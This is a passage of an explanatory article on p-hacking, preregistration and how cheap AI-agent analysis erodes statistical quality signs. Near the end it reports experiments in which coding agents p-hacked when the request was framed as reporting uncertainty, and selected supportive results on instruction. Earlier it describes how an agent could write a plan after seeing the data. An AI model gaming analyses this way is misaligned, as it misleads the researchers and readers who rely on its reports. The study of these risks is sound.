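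Searching for significant results is easier to detect when none of the effects are real, because the best results from many searches vary too little. Faridani calculates that the best of eight independent z-values has a variance of 0.37, while z-values reported without selection must have a variance of at least 1. Checking the variance could help with papers by agents, to which researchers have begun to apply bunching tests. But an agent could report its estimate honestly and choose the smallest of several available standard errors. If that standard error is half the correct size, about a third of nonexistent effects appear significant, and the z-values look exactly like those from a field with honest reporting and many real effects.

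A smooth histogram is therefore weak evidence of honest reporting. Faridani designed a test that, with enough data, can detect any form of selection that leaves a trace in the z-values. It found distortions in 19,155 results from leading economics journals, but no significant ones in 17,680 results from large medical trials. This may be because medical researchers usually have to name their main outcome in advance, which gives them less freedom to report selectively, or because their selective reporting leaves no trace in the z-values.

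### Registration with and without a plan

Economists can preregister a trial on the American Economic Association's registry with only a few basic facts, and a full analysis plan is optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, could therefore study preregistration and analysis plans separately. They examined 314 articles on randomized trials from 15 leading journals. Of these, 83 reported trials that were registered before they ended, and 44 of the 83 had a plan. The researchers used the distribution of z-values to estimate how much more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one.

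| Trials | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 times |
| All preregistered | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 times |

Registration alone made almost no difference. Among preregistered trials, those with a pre-analysis plan had less bunching at the 5% threshold, where their results were about 10 percentage points less likely to fall on the significant side, but there was no difference at the 10% threshold. Trials with a plan also did not bunch significantly less than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered this part of their study and call it exploratory.

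Brodeur and colleagues also compared the papers with their registrations. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles were for outcomes that the registration didn't mention, and eight articles contained no registered outcomes. Many registered outcomes never appeared in the paper. Economics has no norm of disclosing such changes. Psychology and general science journals often require authors to report deviations, but an earlier audit by Franco and colleagues, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, found similar gaps in survey experiments. About 40% of those studies left out some experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some outcomes.

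Authors can also avoid deviating from a registration by making it vague. One registration might name "incidence of cardiac arrest" as its outcome, while another names only "health outcomes", which covers almost anything the authors later decide to report. Estimates in papers with vague registrations were slightly more likely to match a registered outcome (74%, compared with 68% for specific ones). An automated check that tested only whether the outcomes matched would therefore favor vague registrations.

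Only 29 of the 83 trials were registered before they started. Since January 2018, the Association's journals have required authors of field experiments to supply a registration number. Yet only 35% of the test statistics from trials in those journals came from articles whose trials were registered before they ended. Some of these papers may predate the rule, but authors can also meet it with a number obtained after the trial.

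### Careful authors or effective rules

Researchers who choose to write a detailed plan may already be more careful than others. Their papers would then be more reliable even if the plans had no effect, and requiring plans from everyone else would achieve little. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe it as a variant of Goodhart's law.

Comparisons of voluntarily preregistered studies with other studies give mixed results. In *Preregistration in practice* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. The preregistered studies, which had won a badge or a prize for preregistering, did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. But they had larger samples, and the greater power could have produced more true positives, offsetting a fall in false ones. Earlier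 comparisons in psychology found fewer positive results in preregistered work, for example 64% against 79% in one by Schäfer and Schwarz. However, their preregistered group included studies that journals had reviewed before data collection, which is a much stricter arrangement.

For *It must be very hard to publish null results* (2026), Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock used a language model to classify the abstracts of about 100,000 political science articles. Among those that used statistics, 6.3% of preregistered papers reported only null results, compared with 1.7% overall. But 93% of preregistered papers reported at least one significant result, almost the same as the 94% for all papers. Briggs and colleagues warn that even the small difference may come from the kind of author who preregisters.

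A rule that applies to everyone largely removes this problem. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication with their main outcome named, and none of the earlier ones were.

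If the treatments had been equally good in both periods, about six in seven of the early successes would have depended on the authors' freedom to choose what to report. They may not have been, because fewer new heart drugs were being approved in the later period. The early trials also relied more on intermediate outcomes such as blood pressure, which are easier to change than death rates. But the success rate still drops when those trials are excluded. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 7 of the 14 early trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

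The later trials provide the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 found significant benefits on cardiovascular outcomes other than the main one. If researchers had been free to present one of these as the main result, 48% to 56% of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate. Eighteen of the 25 had started before 2000, so the registration requirement probably affected what researchers could report more than how they designed the trials.

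Other evidence on mandates is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study by Oostrom, which found that registration requirements reduced bias towards sponsors' products in drug trials. They also cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, which found no change in p-values near the threshold after medical journals began to require registration. The two findings are compatible if registration stops authors from switching outcomes but not from making small adjustments to the analysis.

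### Registered Reports

*Practical routes to preregistration* describes Registered Reports, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer. Reviewers judge the question, methods and analysis plan before the results exist, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The authors must then follow the plan and get the editor's permission for even minor changes, though they can add unplanned analyses afterwards.

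Registered Reports remove most of the reason to p-hack, because a small p-value no longer helps to get the paper published. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. According to van den Akker and colleagues, the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt, which could also explain part of this gap, but it can't explain why the figure for ordinary papers is so high. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies with a power of 0.48, like the memory study in the first section, would find support only 48% of the time. To reach 96% honestly, researchers would need very large samples and hypotheses that were nearly always true.

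An older example comes from parapsychology, where most scientists expect no real effects. *Registered reports* compares 25 parapsychology Registered Reports with 35 ordinary parapsychology papers. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of tests were significant, compared with 8.4% in the Registered Reports, and differences in topic did not explain the gap. The 8.4% rate is within the margin of error of the 5% expected by chance.

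Research quality doesn't seem to suffer under Registered Reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than similar ordinary papers and no less novel. In half of the pairs, the two papers shared a lead author or a journal, so better authors are less likely to explain the whole difference.

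All of these comparisons count positive results, whether or not they are true. A badly designed trial can miss a real benefit even with a strict plan. But naming an outcome in advance shouldn't change whether a heart drug works, so most of the positive results that disappear under these rules were probably unreliable.

### Larger samples and smaller effects

Requests to justify the sample size have had less consistent effects. Van den Akker and colleagues found larger samples and more power analyses (calculations of how many participants a study needs) in preregistered psychology studies than in others. They also cite Toth and colleagues, who found that 72% of preregistered studies gave a reason for their sample size, compared with 29% of others, but that the studies giving a reason didn't have larger samples. Bakker and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that registration forms recommending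 a power analysis led to no larger samples than forms that didn't. Researchers can easily write a justification for whatever sample they can afford. A stronger incentive may work better, since a funder can refuse to pay for a study that is too small. Studies in a US federal funding scheme that required a power analysis did have more power than others.

A large sample can result from p-hacking. In the economists' survey, nearly 30% said they had at least once collected more data or expanded their sample after analysing what they had. Suppose the memory researchers test 30 people per group, stop if the result is significant, and otherwise recruit 30 more per group and test again. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%, and the papers that needed the second test have twice the sample.

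Authors can also meet a demand for more data by switching to a cheaper source, such as an online panel or a public dataset. It is unclear how often they have done this, though the recent surge of papers based on public health data suggests that free data attract a lot of weak work. Economics gives some indirect evidence that larger samples don't prevent selective reporting. Vu and Faridani's favourable estimates for natural experiments rested mainly on large samples. But one common natural-experiment design, which uses instrumental variables (outside factors that shift the supposed cause), shows more selection than randomized trials. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that a significant result is 4.72 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one for that design, compared with 1.65 times for trials. Simonsohn's objection applies to this comparison too, since researchers working with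 existing data may p-hack in smaller steps.

Large effects have been a less reliable sign. DellaVigna and Linos, cited in the study of journal submissions, compared trials of "nudges", small changes to how people are presented with a choice. Trials in academic journals reported an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, while larger trials by government nudge units found 1.4. Averaging published studies doesn't solve the problem, because the average still reflects how those studies were selected. Kvarven and colleagues, whom Brodeur and colleagues cite, compared meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects with large replications across many laboratories, and the meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large.

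### What the lasting signs had in common

When researchers aimed for a p-value just below 0.05, a large effect or a bare registration number, these signs lost much of their value as evidence of a reliable finding. A main outcome named in advance and a journal's acceptance before the results were known, as in Registered Reports, seem to have kept their value, and a detailed plan may have too. Authors could obtain the first three signs after seeing the data, and few readers checked how. With the other three, authors committed to a choice before they knew which choice would give the result they wanted, and someone else could compare the paper with that commitment. Registered Reports also removed most of the reward for a positive result.

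A detailed plan may also have been a useful sign partly because it takes a person a long time to write, which discourages authors who don't intend to follow it. An agent can write one in minutes. If the data already exist, the agent can also run the analyses first and then write a plan that predicts the best result. The registry would show a detailed plan dated before the paper, and anyone comparing the two would find no deviations.

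## Mathematical models: what cheap analysis does to each sign

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what a sign is worth when extra analyses cost almost nothing. In odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds (R in the first section's formula) are the odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone sees the result, and the posterior odds are those odds after a reader has seen the sign.

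Suppose 20% of the hypotheses in a field are true, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, and every study has 80% power. If each researcher runs one planned analysis, 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones reach significance at the 0.05 threshold. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16, which makes the posterior odds 4 to 1, so 80% of significant findings are true.

If each researcher runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best one, a false hypothesis fails all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it passes 64% of the time. True hypotheses almost always pass. The ratio of the true pass rate to the false pass rate falls to 1.6, and only 28% of significant findings are true, little more than the 20% a reader would have assumed without seeing the paper.

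| Independent analyses | False hypotheses that pass | Likelihood ratio | Significant findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.01 | 20% |

The first few extra analyses remove most of a sign's value as evidence. In a field where researchers already tried five specifications by hand, agents that try a thousand can only remove the value that was left.

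### Stricter thresholds

A journal that knew about the 20 analyses could lower its threshold to 0.0025, one-twentieth of 0.05. A false hypothesis would then pass about 5% of the time, as before. But the new threshold would also apply to researchers who run a single analysis, and their power would drop from 80% to 41%. They would need about 1.9 times as much data to restore it. Researchers who run 20 analyses would lose much less power, because a true hypothesis gets 20 chances to pass.

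How strict the threshold needs to be depends on how long people search, which may depend on the threshold. McCloskey and Michaillat (2026) model this feedback in *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*. They look for critical values (the z-value a result must exceed) that keep spurious findings at the intended rate even after researchers adjust their p-hacking to the new standard. In the version they calibrated to medical science, this requires one-fifth of the usual significance level, so 0.05 becomes 0.01 and the critical z-value rises from 1.96 to 2.58.

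Dividing by five is about right for someone who makes five independent attempts. A simple stopping process shows how the correction grows as attempts get cheaper. Suppose that after each failed analysis of a false hypothesis, the researcher runs another with probability g and otherwise gives up. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, the threshold for each analysis must be

a = 0.05 × (1 − g) / (1 − 0.05g)

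If g is 0.8, the threshold is 0.0104, close to McCloskey and Michaillat's figure. If g is 0.999, the threshold is about 0.00005, which corresponds to a z-value of 4.0. A single planned analysis then has a power of only 11%, and restoring it to 80% would take three times as much data. That may be feasible for an online survey, but not for a trial of a rare disease.

A uniform threshold treats every author as if they had searched equally hard. Gunsilius and colleagues instead correct each p-value for how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result:

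corrected p-value = reported p-value × selection multiplier

The multiplier is the probability that the agent reports this analysis when its p-value is at least this small, divided by the probability that it reports this analysis at all. In one example, an agent chooses between two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. This fairly mild preference for good results raises the first analysis's false-positive rate from 5% to 9.75%. If the choice doesn't depend on the results, the multiplier is 1, and the p-value keeps its ordinary meaning however many other analyses the agent looked at.

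Counting analyses can therefore overcorrect or undercorrect. Gunsilius and colleagues had an agent reanalyse a well-known study of minimum wages. The agent counted the 26 specifications it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The multiplier, which they estimated by rerunning the agent on parts of the data, gave 0.053. The agent's list was also incomplete, because in at least a quarter of the reruns it chose an analysis outside the original 26.

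### Effect size

If there is no effect, the largest of 20 independent estimates is on average 1.9 standard errors above zero, and the largest of 100 is 2.5 above. In the memory-training study from the first section, with 30 people per group, the standard error is 0.26 standard deviations. If the training did nothing, the largest gain on 20 independent outcome measures would average 0.48 standard deviations, close to the 0.55 in the study's abstract. With 300 people per group, the largest gain on even 100 measures would average only about 0.20.

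Further searching raises the best result less and less. With a million independent tries, the best result from luck alone would be about 4.9 standard errors from zero. An effect of half a standard deviation with 300 people per group is 6.1 standard errors from zero, and reaching that by luck would take a billion tries or more. So even after a long search, an effect many standard errors from zero is very unlikely to be luck. If the hypothesis is false, the likely causes are bias, a bug or fabrication.

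Selection also distorts the average effect across a literature, even if nobody searches within a study. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) has a formula for this, in which a share s of the results below some cutoff goes unpublished:

bias = σ × s φ(z) / (1 − s Φ(−z))

Here σ is the typical random error of a study, and z is how far the true effect lies above the cutoff, in units of σ. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the probability that a result falls below the cutoff. If the true effect is exactly at the cutoff and half of the results below it go unpublished, the average published result is 0.27σ above the true effect. If 85% go unpublished, the paper's illustrative rate for AI-assisted research, the bias is 0.59σ.

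### Sample size

Large samples reduce random error but not bias. Suppose a flaw in how a database was built creates a correlation of 0.02 between two unrelated variables. The expected z-value is then about 0.02 times the square root of the number of records.

| Records | Expected z-value | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | Almost 100% |

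With 100,000 records, the typical p-value is about three in ten billion. The large sample and small p-value show only that the flaw is not a chance pattern. If every false hypothesis has a bias of this size, significance has a likelihood ratio of 1. If only one false hypothesis in ten does, the ratio still can't exceed 6.9 at the 0.05 threshold, however large the sample.

The effect size is more useful here, since a correlation of 0.02 accounts for only 0.04% of the variation. A reader who knows the rough size of the biases in such databases could ignore any smaller effect.

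### Preregistration

If an agent preregisters the best of 20 analyses it has already run, its significant results have a likelihood ratio of 1.6, the same as without preregistration. If readers can't tell these studies from honest ones, they have to use one ratio for all preregistered significant results. That ratio falls from 16 to 7.5 if one preregistered study in ten is of this kind, and to 2.6 if half are. One in ten is enough to halve the ratio because false hypotheses reach significance 64% of the time in these studies, compared with 5% in honest ones, so these studies produce more than half of the false positives.

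The number of plans also matters when they all test the same claim. If a laboratory preregisters 20 such tests, each in a new sample, and publishes only the one that worked, the ratio is again 1.6. If the 20 plans instead test 20 different claims, four of the claims would be true in the example. The laboratory could expect 3.2 significant results from those four and 0.8 from the 16 false ones, so 80% of what it published would still be true.

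In that case, easier testing does harm by lowering the prior odds that a tested idea is true. Researchers who can run only a few studies have reason to test ideas they already find plausible. If agents also test long lists of ideas of which only 2% are true, then at a likelihood ratio of 16, about 25% of the significant results from those lists are true. Even an honest preregistration doesn't raise these prior odds, and a reader can't see them in the paper.

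Researchers also disagree about how well preregistration and similar signs track truth in the first place. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that their theoretical grounding is contested or incomplete, and that treating them as necessary and sufficient marks of good science slows progress. The ratio of 16 for honest preregistration follows from the example's assumptions, and nobody has measured the real figure.

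### A search through 25,920 specifications

Real specifications are correlated, so 20 of them usually count for fewer than 20 independent tries. *p-hacking-skills*, an open-source package for studying p-hacking, gives some idea of how much the correlation matters. Its documentation describes a search of an artificial dataset that follows the same units over time and has no treatment effect. Different choices of outcome, control variables, sample and standard errors gave 25,920 specifications.

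The package sampled 1,000 of these, and the lowest p-value was 0.001. It then repeated the search on 200 datasets with no effect and found a p-value at least that low in 64% of them. The p-value corrected for the search was therefore about 0.64.

A thousand independent tests would produce a p-value that small about 63% of the time, so correlation seems to have given no protection. This is probably because many specifications used standard errors that were too small. Of the significant specifications, 60% used standard errors that don't allow for similarity between repeated observations of the same unit. Correlation makes a search less productive, but including faulty methods can offset that.

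The whole grid took about twelve seconds to run, and 1,268 specifications (4.9%) were significant, almost exactly what chance would give. A reader who saw the full grid would find nothing remarkable, but one who saw only 50 of the significant specifications would think the result had survived 50 checks.

A search can find a false positive without running the full grid. *p-hacking-skills* also timed a search that starts from the preregistered specification, changes one choice at a time to lower the p-value, and stops at significance or after 60 specifications. The last column below gives the number of independent analyses that would produce each success rate.

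| Study design, with no true effect | Specifications available | Searches reaching significance | Median seconds | Equivalent independent analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares changes between groups | 25,920 | 48% | 1.1 | 13 |
| The same, with treatment starting at different times | 3,456 | 67% | 0.16 | 22 |
| Compares cases on either side of a cutoff | 20,736 | 97% | 0.89 | 68 |
| Uses instrumental variables | 672 | 33% | 0.04 | 8 |

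The number of available specifications is a poor guide to the risk of a false positive, and a reader would learn more from knowing which ones were available. The cutoff design produces a false positive more often than 60 independent tests at the 5% level would, which is possible only if some of its options have false-positive rates above 5%. In the package's full grid for that design, every significant specification combined a bias-corrected estimate with a standard error that ignored the correction.

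Another of the package's simulations is about sample size. A researcher runs a pilot study and continues to a larger one only if the pilot has p < 0.10. When there is no effect, the false-positive rate is the normal 5% if the paper reports only the new data, but 17% if it adds the pilot data, even though the sample is then larger.

### The cost of a false sign

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how a sign can carry information even if it is worthless in itself. In his model, employers can't observe how able a job applicant is, but able people can get a degree with less effort and expense. If the higher wage that a degree brings justifies that effort and expense only for able applicants, only they will get degrees. Employers can then use degrees to identify able applicants, even if the courses teach nothing useful.

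A significant p-value can work the same way. With 80% power, a researcher needs an average of 1.25 independent analyses to reach significance if the hypothesis is true, and 20 if it is false. Suppose a publication is worth 100 hours of work. If each analysis takes 10 hours, reaching significance takes an average of 12.5 hours for the true hypothesis and 200 for the false one, so only the true one is worth pursuing. If an agent runs each analysis in five minutes, the averages fall to about 6 minutes and 100 minutes. The false hypothesis still takes 16 times as long, but both are now well worth pursuing.

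So what matters is whether the extra cost of a false claim exceeds the reward, and a constant ratio of costs doesn't ensure that. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) derives a similar condition for an editor who gives more careful review to papers of broader scope. A weaker researcher will not imitate a stronger one as long as

gain from the more careful review ≤ extra cost of drafting the broader paper

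As drafting gets cheaper, the right-hand side shrinks and the editor can no longer tell the two apart by scope.

The extra burden on false claims can come from a penalty instead of the work of producing the paper. If an author who makes a false claim has a one in four chance of being caught and would then lose the equivalent of 500 hours, the expected loss is 125 hours. False claims are then no longer worth making, even if the analysis takes no effort. This only works if someone checks often enough and the author, rather than a disposable account, bears the loss.

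Spence's applicants differ only in ability. In Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik's model, people also differ in how well they can manipulate a sign. If everyone inflated it by the same amount, readers could subtract that amount, but when the amount varies, a high value may come from a good finding or a skilled manipulator. Higher rewards or easier manipulation then make the sign more informative about manipulation skill and less informative about quality. Frankel and Kartik also find that readers can do better by committing to give such a sign less weight than its current accuracy would justify, because authors then have less reason to inflate it.

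This suggests that unequal access to good agents might do more harm than equal access. But even with equal access, readers can't use a pass-or-fail sign such as p < 0.05 to tell papers apart once every paper passes. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) finds this for automated checks of manuscripts. Authors can run the same tool before they submit and fix whatever it flags without improving the research. If this is easy enough, every paper passes. Refusing to certify papers that no expert has read then makes the certificate more valuable only if fewer than half of all papers are good.

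The same pressure affects how authors divide their effort. You and colleagues assume that reviewers verify a share q of papers and judge the rest by proxies, which equal the paper's true value plus an unrelated error. The correlation between scores and true value is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

where r is the variance of the proxy error divided by the variance of true value. Suppose the two variances are equal and reviewers can verify everything. If the number of papers doubles and reviewing capacity stays the same, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.89. If the number grows tenfold, it falls to 0.74.

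That decline is gradual, but authors' behavior can change abruptly. In the model, authors put no effort into truth if the return on improving the proxies, multiplied by 1 − q, is at least as high as the return on the first bit of real research. If these returns are 1.2 and 1, authors still do some real research when reviewers verify half of the papers, but none when they verify a tenth. Scores might still look fairly accurate at that point. The formula may also overestimate ρ, because it assumes that proxy errors are unrelated to quality. If authors with weak results work harder on the proxies, the correlation will be lower.

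In the model in *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a journal's endorsement improves on a purely technical check only if the journal's relative reward for presentation stays below a threshold, which depends on production costs. Rewarding presentation less can make the endorsement more credible, but it may also reduce the number of genuine submissions.

### Editorial screening when science is cheap

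Economists often support a main result with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, an April 2026 working paper by the statistician Nic Fishman and the economist Gabriel Sekeres, models what happens to this practice as checks become easy to run. The blogger dyb summarises the paper in a post with the same title.

In the model, a journal first commits to a rule that sets the probability of acceptance based on the evidence an author discloses. The author's hypothesis has no effect, a moderate effect or an extreme effect, but she doesn't know which. She runs tests one at a time, each at a fixed cost, and their p-values are correlated. After each test, she uses what she has learned so far to decide whether another is worth the cost. When she stops, she discloses whichever results give the best chance of acceptance,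 and the journal can't see what she left out.

An author with poor early results gives up if more tests would take a lot of time or money, but if they take little, she continues until she has enough good results to show. A simpler version of the model by Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose each check passes 5% of the time if the hypothesis is false and 80% of the time if it is true, independently of the others, and the editor requires three passes. An editor who assumed the three checks were chosen at random would calculate a likelihood ratio of 16³, or 4,096, and be 99.9% sure of the claim. But if the author ran 100 checks and reported three that passed, a false hypothesis would have had an 88% chance of producing at least three passes. The true ratio is then 1.13, and the claim has a 22% chance of being true.

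If the required number of passes is fixed, the probability falls back towards the prior of 20% as the author's search grows. For the requirement to stay informative, that number must grow in proportion to the number of tests the author can afford. Fishman and Sekeres propose doing this by requiring a certain number of significant results from a set of tests that expands as the cost per test falls. According to dyb, they prove that a stricter p-value threshold is always worse than requiring more disclosed passes, because it mainly makes authors search longer. McCloskey and Michaillat's threshold holds down false positives in their model, but journals in that model choose only how strict to be, not how much authors must disclose.

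Fishman and Sekeres also prove a limit on every possible rule: no editor can separate good papers from empty ones faster than the information in the disclosed evidence allows. Sekeres's simpler model gives a formula for tests that the author did not select. If an editor requires a share λ of r such tests to pass, a false hypothesis gets through with a probability of at most

exp(−r × D), where D = λ ln(λ/0.05) + (1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/0.95)

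Requiring half of the tests to pass gives D = 0.83. With ten tests, a false hypothesis passes at most once in 4,000 attempts, and each further test divides that bound by about 2.3.

Sekeres therefore suggests that editors pick checks at random from a list fixed before anyone has seen the results. Passing one randomly picked check has the full likelihood ratio of 16, however long the author searched, and passing two has a ratio of 256. But authors can still search over hypotheses. If an editor runs all 20 reasonable tests of a claim and accepts it when at least five pass, a single false claim has a 0.26% chance of being accepted. An agent that privately screens 1,000 false claims has a 92% chance of finding at least one that will be accepted. Sekeres says that neither the working paper nor the later note solves this larger game, in which authors choose the claim and shape the list of tests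 to suit the editor's rule.

For the empirical part, Fishman and Sekeres built a system in which one AI agent lists the reasonable specifications for a published paper, another edits the list, and the system then runs only the specifications on it. Its results for 39 economics papers closely matched independent reanalyses by humans. They then ran 5,793 specifications from about 100 papers. Three groups fit the results best, centred on t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of about 1.6, 3.9 and 7.9. The weakest group made up 62% of the results.

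Automation makes an analysis an estimated 172 times faster, based on 14 minutes for one automated reproduction and 40 hours for the fastest human reanalysis. The median paper reported 50 regressions. At the automated speed, a journal would need about 7,000 passing checks per paper to keep false discoveries at 5% of accepted papers.

Fishman and Sekeres offer this figure as an argument that counting checks no longer makes sense, and the figure is very uncertain. The cost ratio comes from a single timing, and nearly all of the papers were observational studies in economics. The group they treat as having no effect is centred on a t-statistic of 1.6, whereas results with no true effect would be centred on zero. With a random error of 1, findings in this group would pass the 0.05 threshold in 36% of specifications, so some of them may be small real effects. The calculation also counts every finding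 in the strongest group as true, although a large t-statistic may come from bias.

The assumption about correlation may be the most serious weakness. Fishman and Sekeres found a correlation of only 0.15 between successive specifications, so they count 100 checks as roughly 85 independent ones. But every specification for a paper uses largely the same data. If the sample is unusual by chance, most of the checks will be wrong together, and even running 7,000 of them can't reveal the problem. The note assumes full independence, which Sekeres calls a failing in the note itself.

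### Assumptions behind the results

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Twenty tries cut the likelihood ratio from 16 to 1.6 | The analyses are independent, and readers see only the best one |
| A threshold of 0.0025 undoes the inflation | Authors don't respond by searching longer, and their standard errors are correct |
| The best of 20 estimates is 1.9 standard errors too high | There is no true effect, and all estimates are equally precise |
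| Large samples certify bias | The bias doesn't shrink as data are added, and readers ignore the size of the effect |
| A preregistered result keeps its ratio of 16 | The author hasn't seen the data, files one plan per claim and follows it |
| A fixed number of chosen checks becomes worthless | Authors can hide failures and have many different checks to try |
| Random checks keep their value | Someone fixed the list in advance, and the author didn't choose the claim because it would pass |
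| Cheap production ends separation | Rewards stay the same, and authors of false claims pay no later penalty |

### When cheap analysis helps

Several of these assumptions fail if agents disclose everything they run. In the search of 25,920 specifications, the full grid showed plainly that there was no effect. If the grid also marks which specification the author had planned, it is at least as informative as an ordinary paper, because the reader can look up that specification and ignore the rest. Human researchers could rarely produce such a grid. Requiring 7,000 passing checks is impractical for a journal table, but *p-hacking-skills* ran more than three times that many specifications in twelve seconds. Its dataset with no effect would have failed the requirement, with only 1,268 passes.

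Agents might also make fewer mistakes than humans. Suppose 5% of human analyses contain an error that produces a significant result whether or not the hypothesis is true. In the running example, these errors cut the likelihood ratio of a single planned analysis from 16 to 8.3. If agents made such errors in only 1% of analyses, the ratio would be 13.5, and the share of significant findings that are true would rise from about 68% to 77%. But this gain is small compared with the loss from searching. If an agent ran three independent analyses and reported the best, the ratio would be below 8.3 even if the agent never made a mistake.

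AI that makes analysis easier can also make checking easier. In the model by You and colleagues, the share of papers that reviewers verify depends on their capacity relative to the number of claims and the effort needed to check each one. If AI increases that capacity as fast as it increases the number of claims, scores stay as accurate as before.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* models AI as producing studies much faster but with more highly correlated errors. As the AI share of research rises from zero, knowledge improves at first because the extra studies cancel out random noise. Beyond some point, the shared errors and missing null results outweigh this benefit, so a mix of human and AI research is best. The best AI share is lower in mature fields, which already have many studies and gain less from more. It is also lower the more AI use suppresses null results,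 so the same agents would be worth using more widely if they reported their null results.

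## Experiments with AI agents that analyse data

The calculations in the previous section mostly assume an agent that tries many specifications and reports the best one. Real agents do this only in some situations. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave agents data and a question, changed the wording of the request, and compared the results.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways an analyst can go wrong. A failure of intelligence is choosing methods that don't suit the question, and a failure of integrity is departing from what the methods show when someone wants a different answer. People who discuss human p-hacking usually assume that researchers, at least those who publish in top journals, can choose suitable methods, and worry about their integrity. In the experiments with agents, the agents failed in both ways.

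### Asking for significance and asking for uncertainty

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would p-hack on request. Balani and Panda (2026) describe the design and main results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. Two agents received the data from four published political science studies, each of which used a different research design and found a null or near-null result. Eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. Each agent ran each prompt ten times on each study, for a total of 640 sessions.

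Both agents' estimates were stable under ordinary prompts. They were also stable when the prompt openly asked for significant results, because the agents refused such requests as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented searching through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many of them and their estimates grew.

The refusals are less reassuring than they look, because the request that succeeded resembles one an honest researcher might make. Showing how much an estimate varies across defensible analyses is good practice, and it becomes p-hacking only when someone presents the most favourable estimate as the main result. Developers would find it hard to train agents to refuse every such request without also making them refuse ordinary robustness checks. Readers would also struggle to detect the p-hacking, since the finished paper could present the search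 as a sign of careful work.

How much the estimates grew depended on how much freedom the research design left the analyst. A randomized trial usually leaves less than an observational study, and a single control variable is enough to show why. In a simple regression, adding one changes the estimate by

change in estimate = effect of the control variable on the outcome × difference in that variable between the groups

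Suppose that in the memory-training study from the first section, people recall 0.2 fewer words for each extra year of age, and ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. If volunteers had chosen whether to train, and those who did were ten years younger on average, adjusting for age would reduce the estimated effect from 3 words to 1. With random assignment and 300 people per group, the average ages would typically differ by only 1.2 years, so the same adjustment would change the estimate by about 0.2 words. With 30 per group, the change would be about 0.8 words, so an analyst could still shift the result of a small trial somewhat by choosing whether to adjust for age.

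An effect size from an agent's analysis of a large randomized trial deserves more trust than one from an observational study if the agent had only one outcome to analyse. Randomization doesn't stop an agent from choosing among twenty outcomes or a dozen subgroups.

### Estimates and verdicts

An agent's written conclusion may change even if its estimates stay stable. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using the same data. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each on every version of the prompt. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed international survey data, and produced a table of estimates and a conclusion.

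Alizadeh and colleagues separate two layers of the work. The design layer covers the choice of measures, countries, models and standard errors. The verdict layer turns the resulting estimates into an answer, for instance by counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Trying many designs can usefully show how much the answer depends on them. But if the verdict rule is loose, a wide range of estimates lets the author pick a conclusion.

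With a neutral prompt, Claude Code estimated 1,058 models over its 20 runs and Codex 359, while 20 randomly chosen human teams had estimated 342. On average, 77% of the estimates in a Claude Code run were not significant, compared with 61% for Codex and 59% for the humans. Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis had support in two runs and Codex in three, which is close to the human rate of 8 teams in 72.

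Another version of the prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Estimates significant in the predicted direction | Runs that found support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
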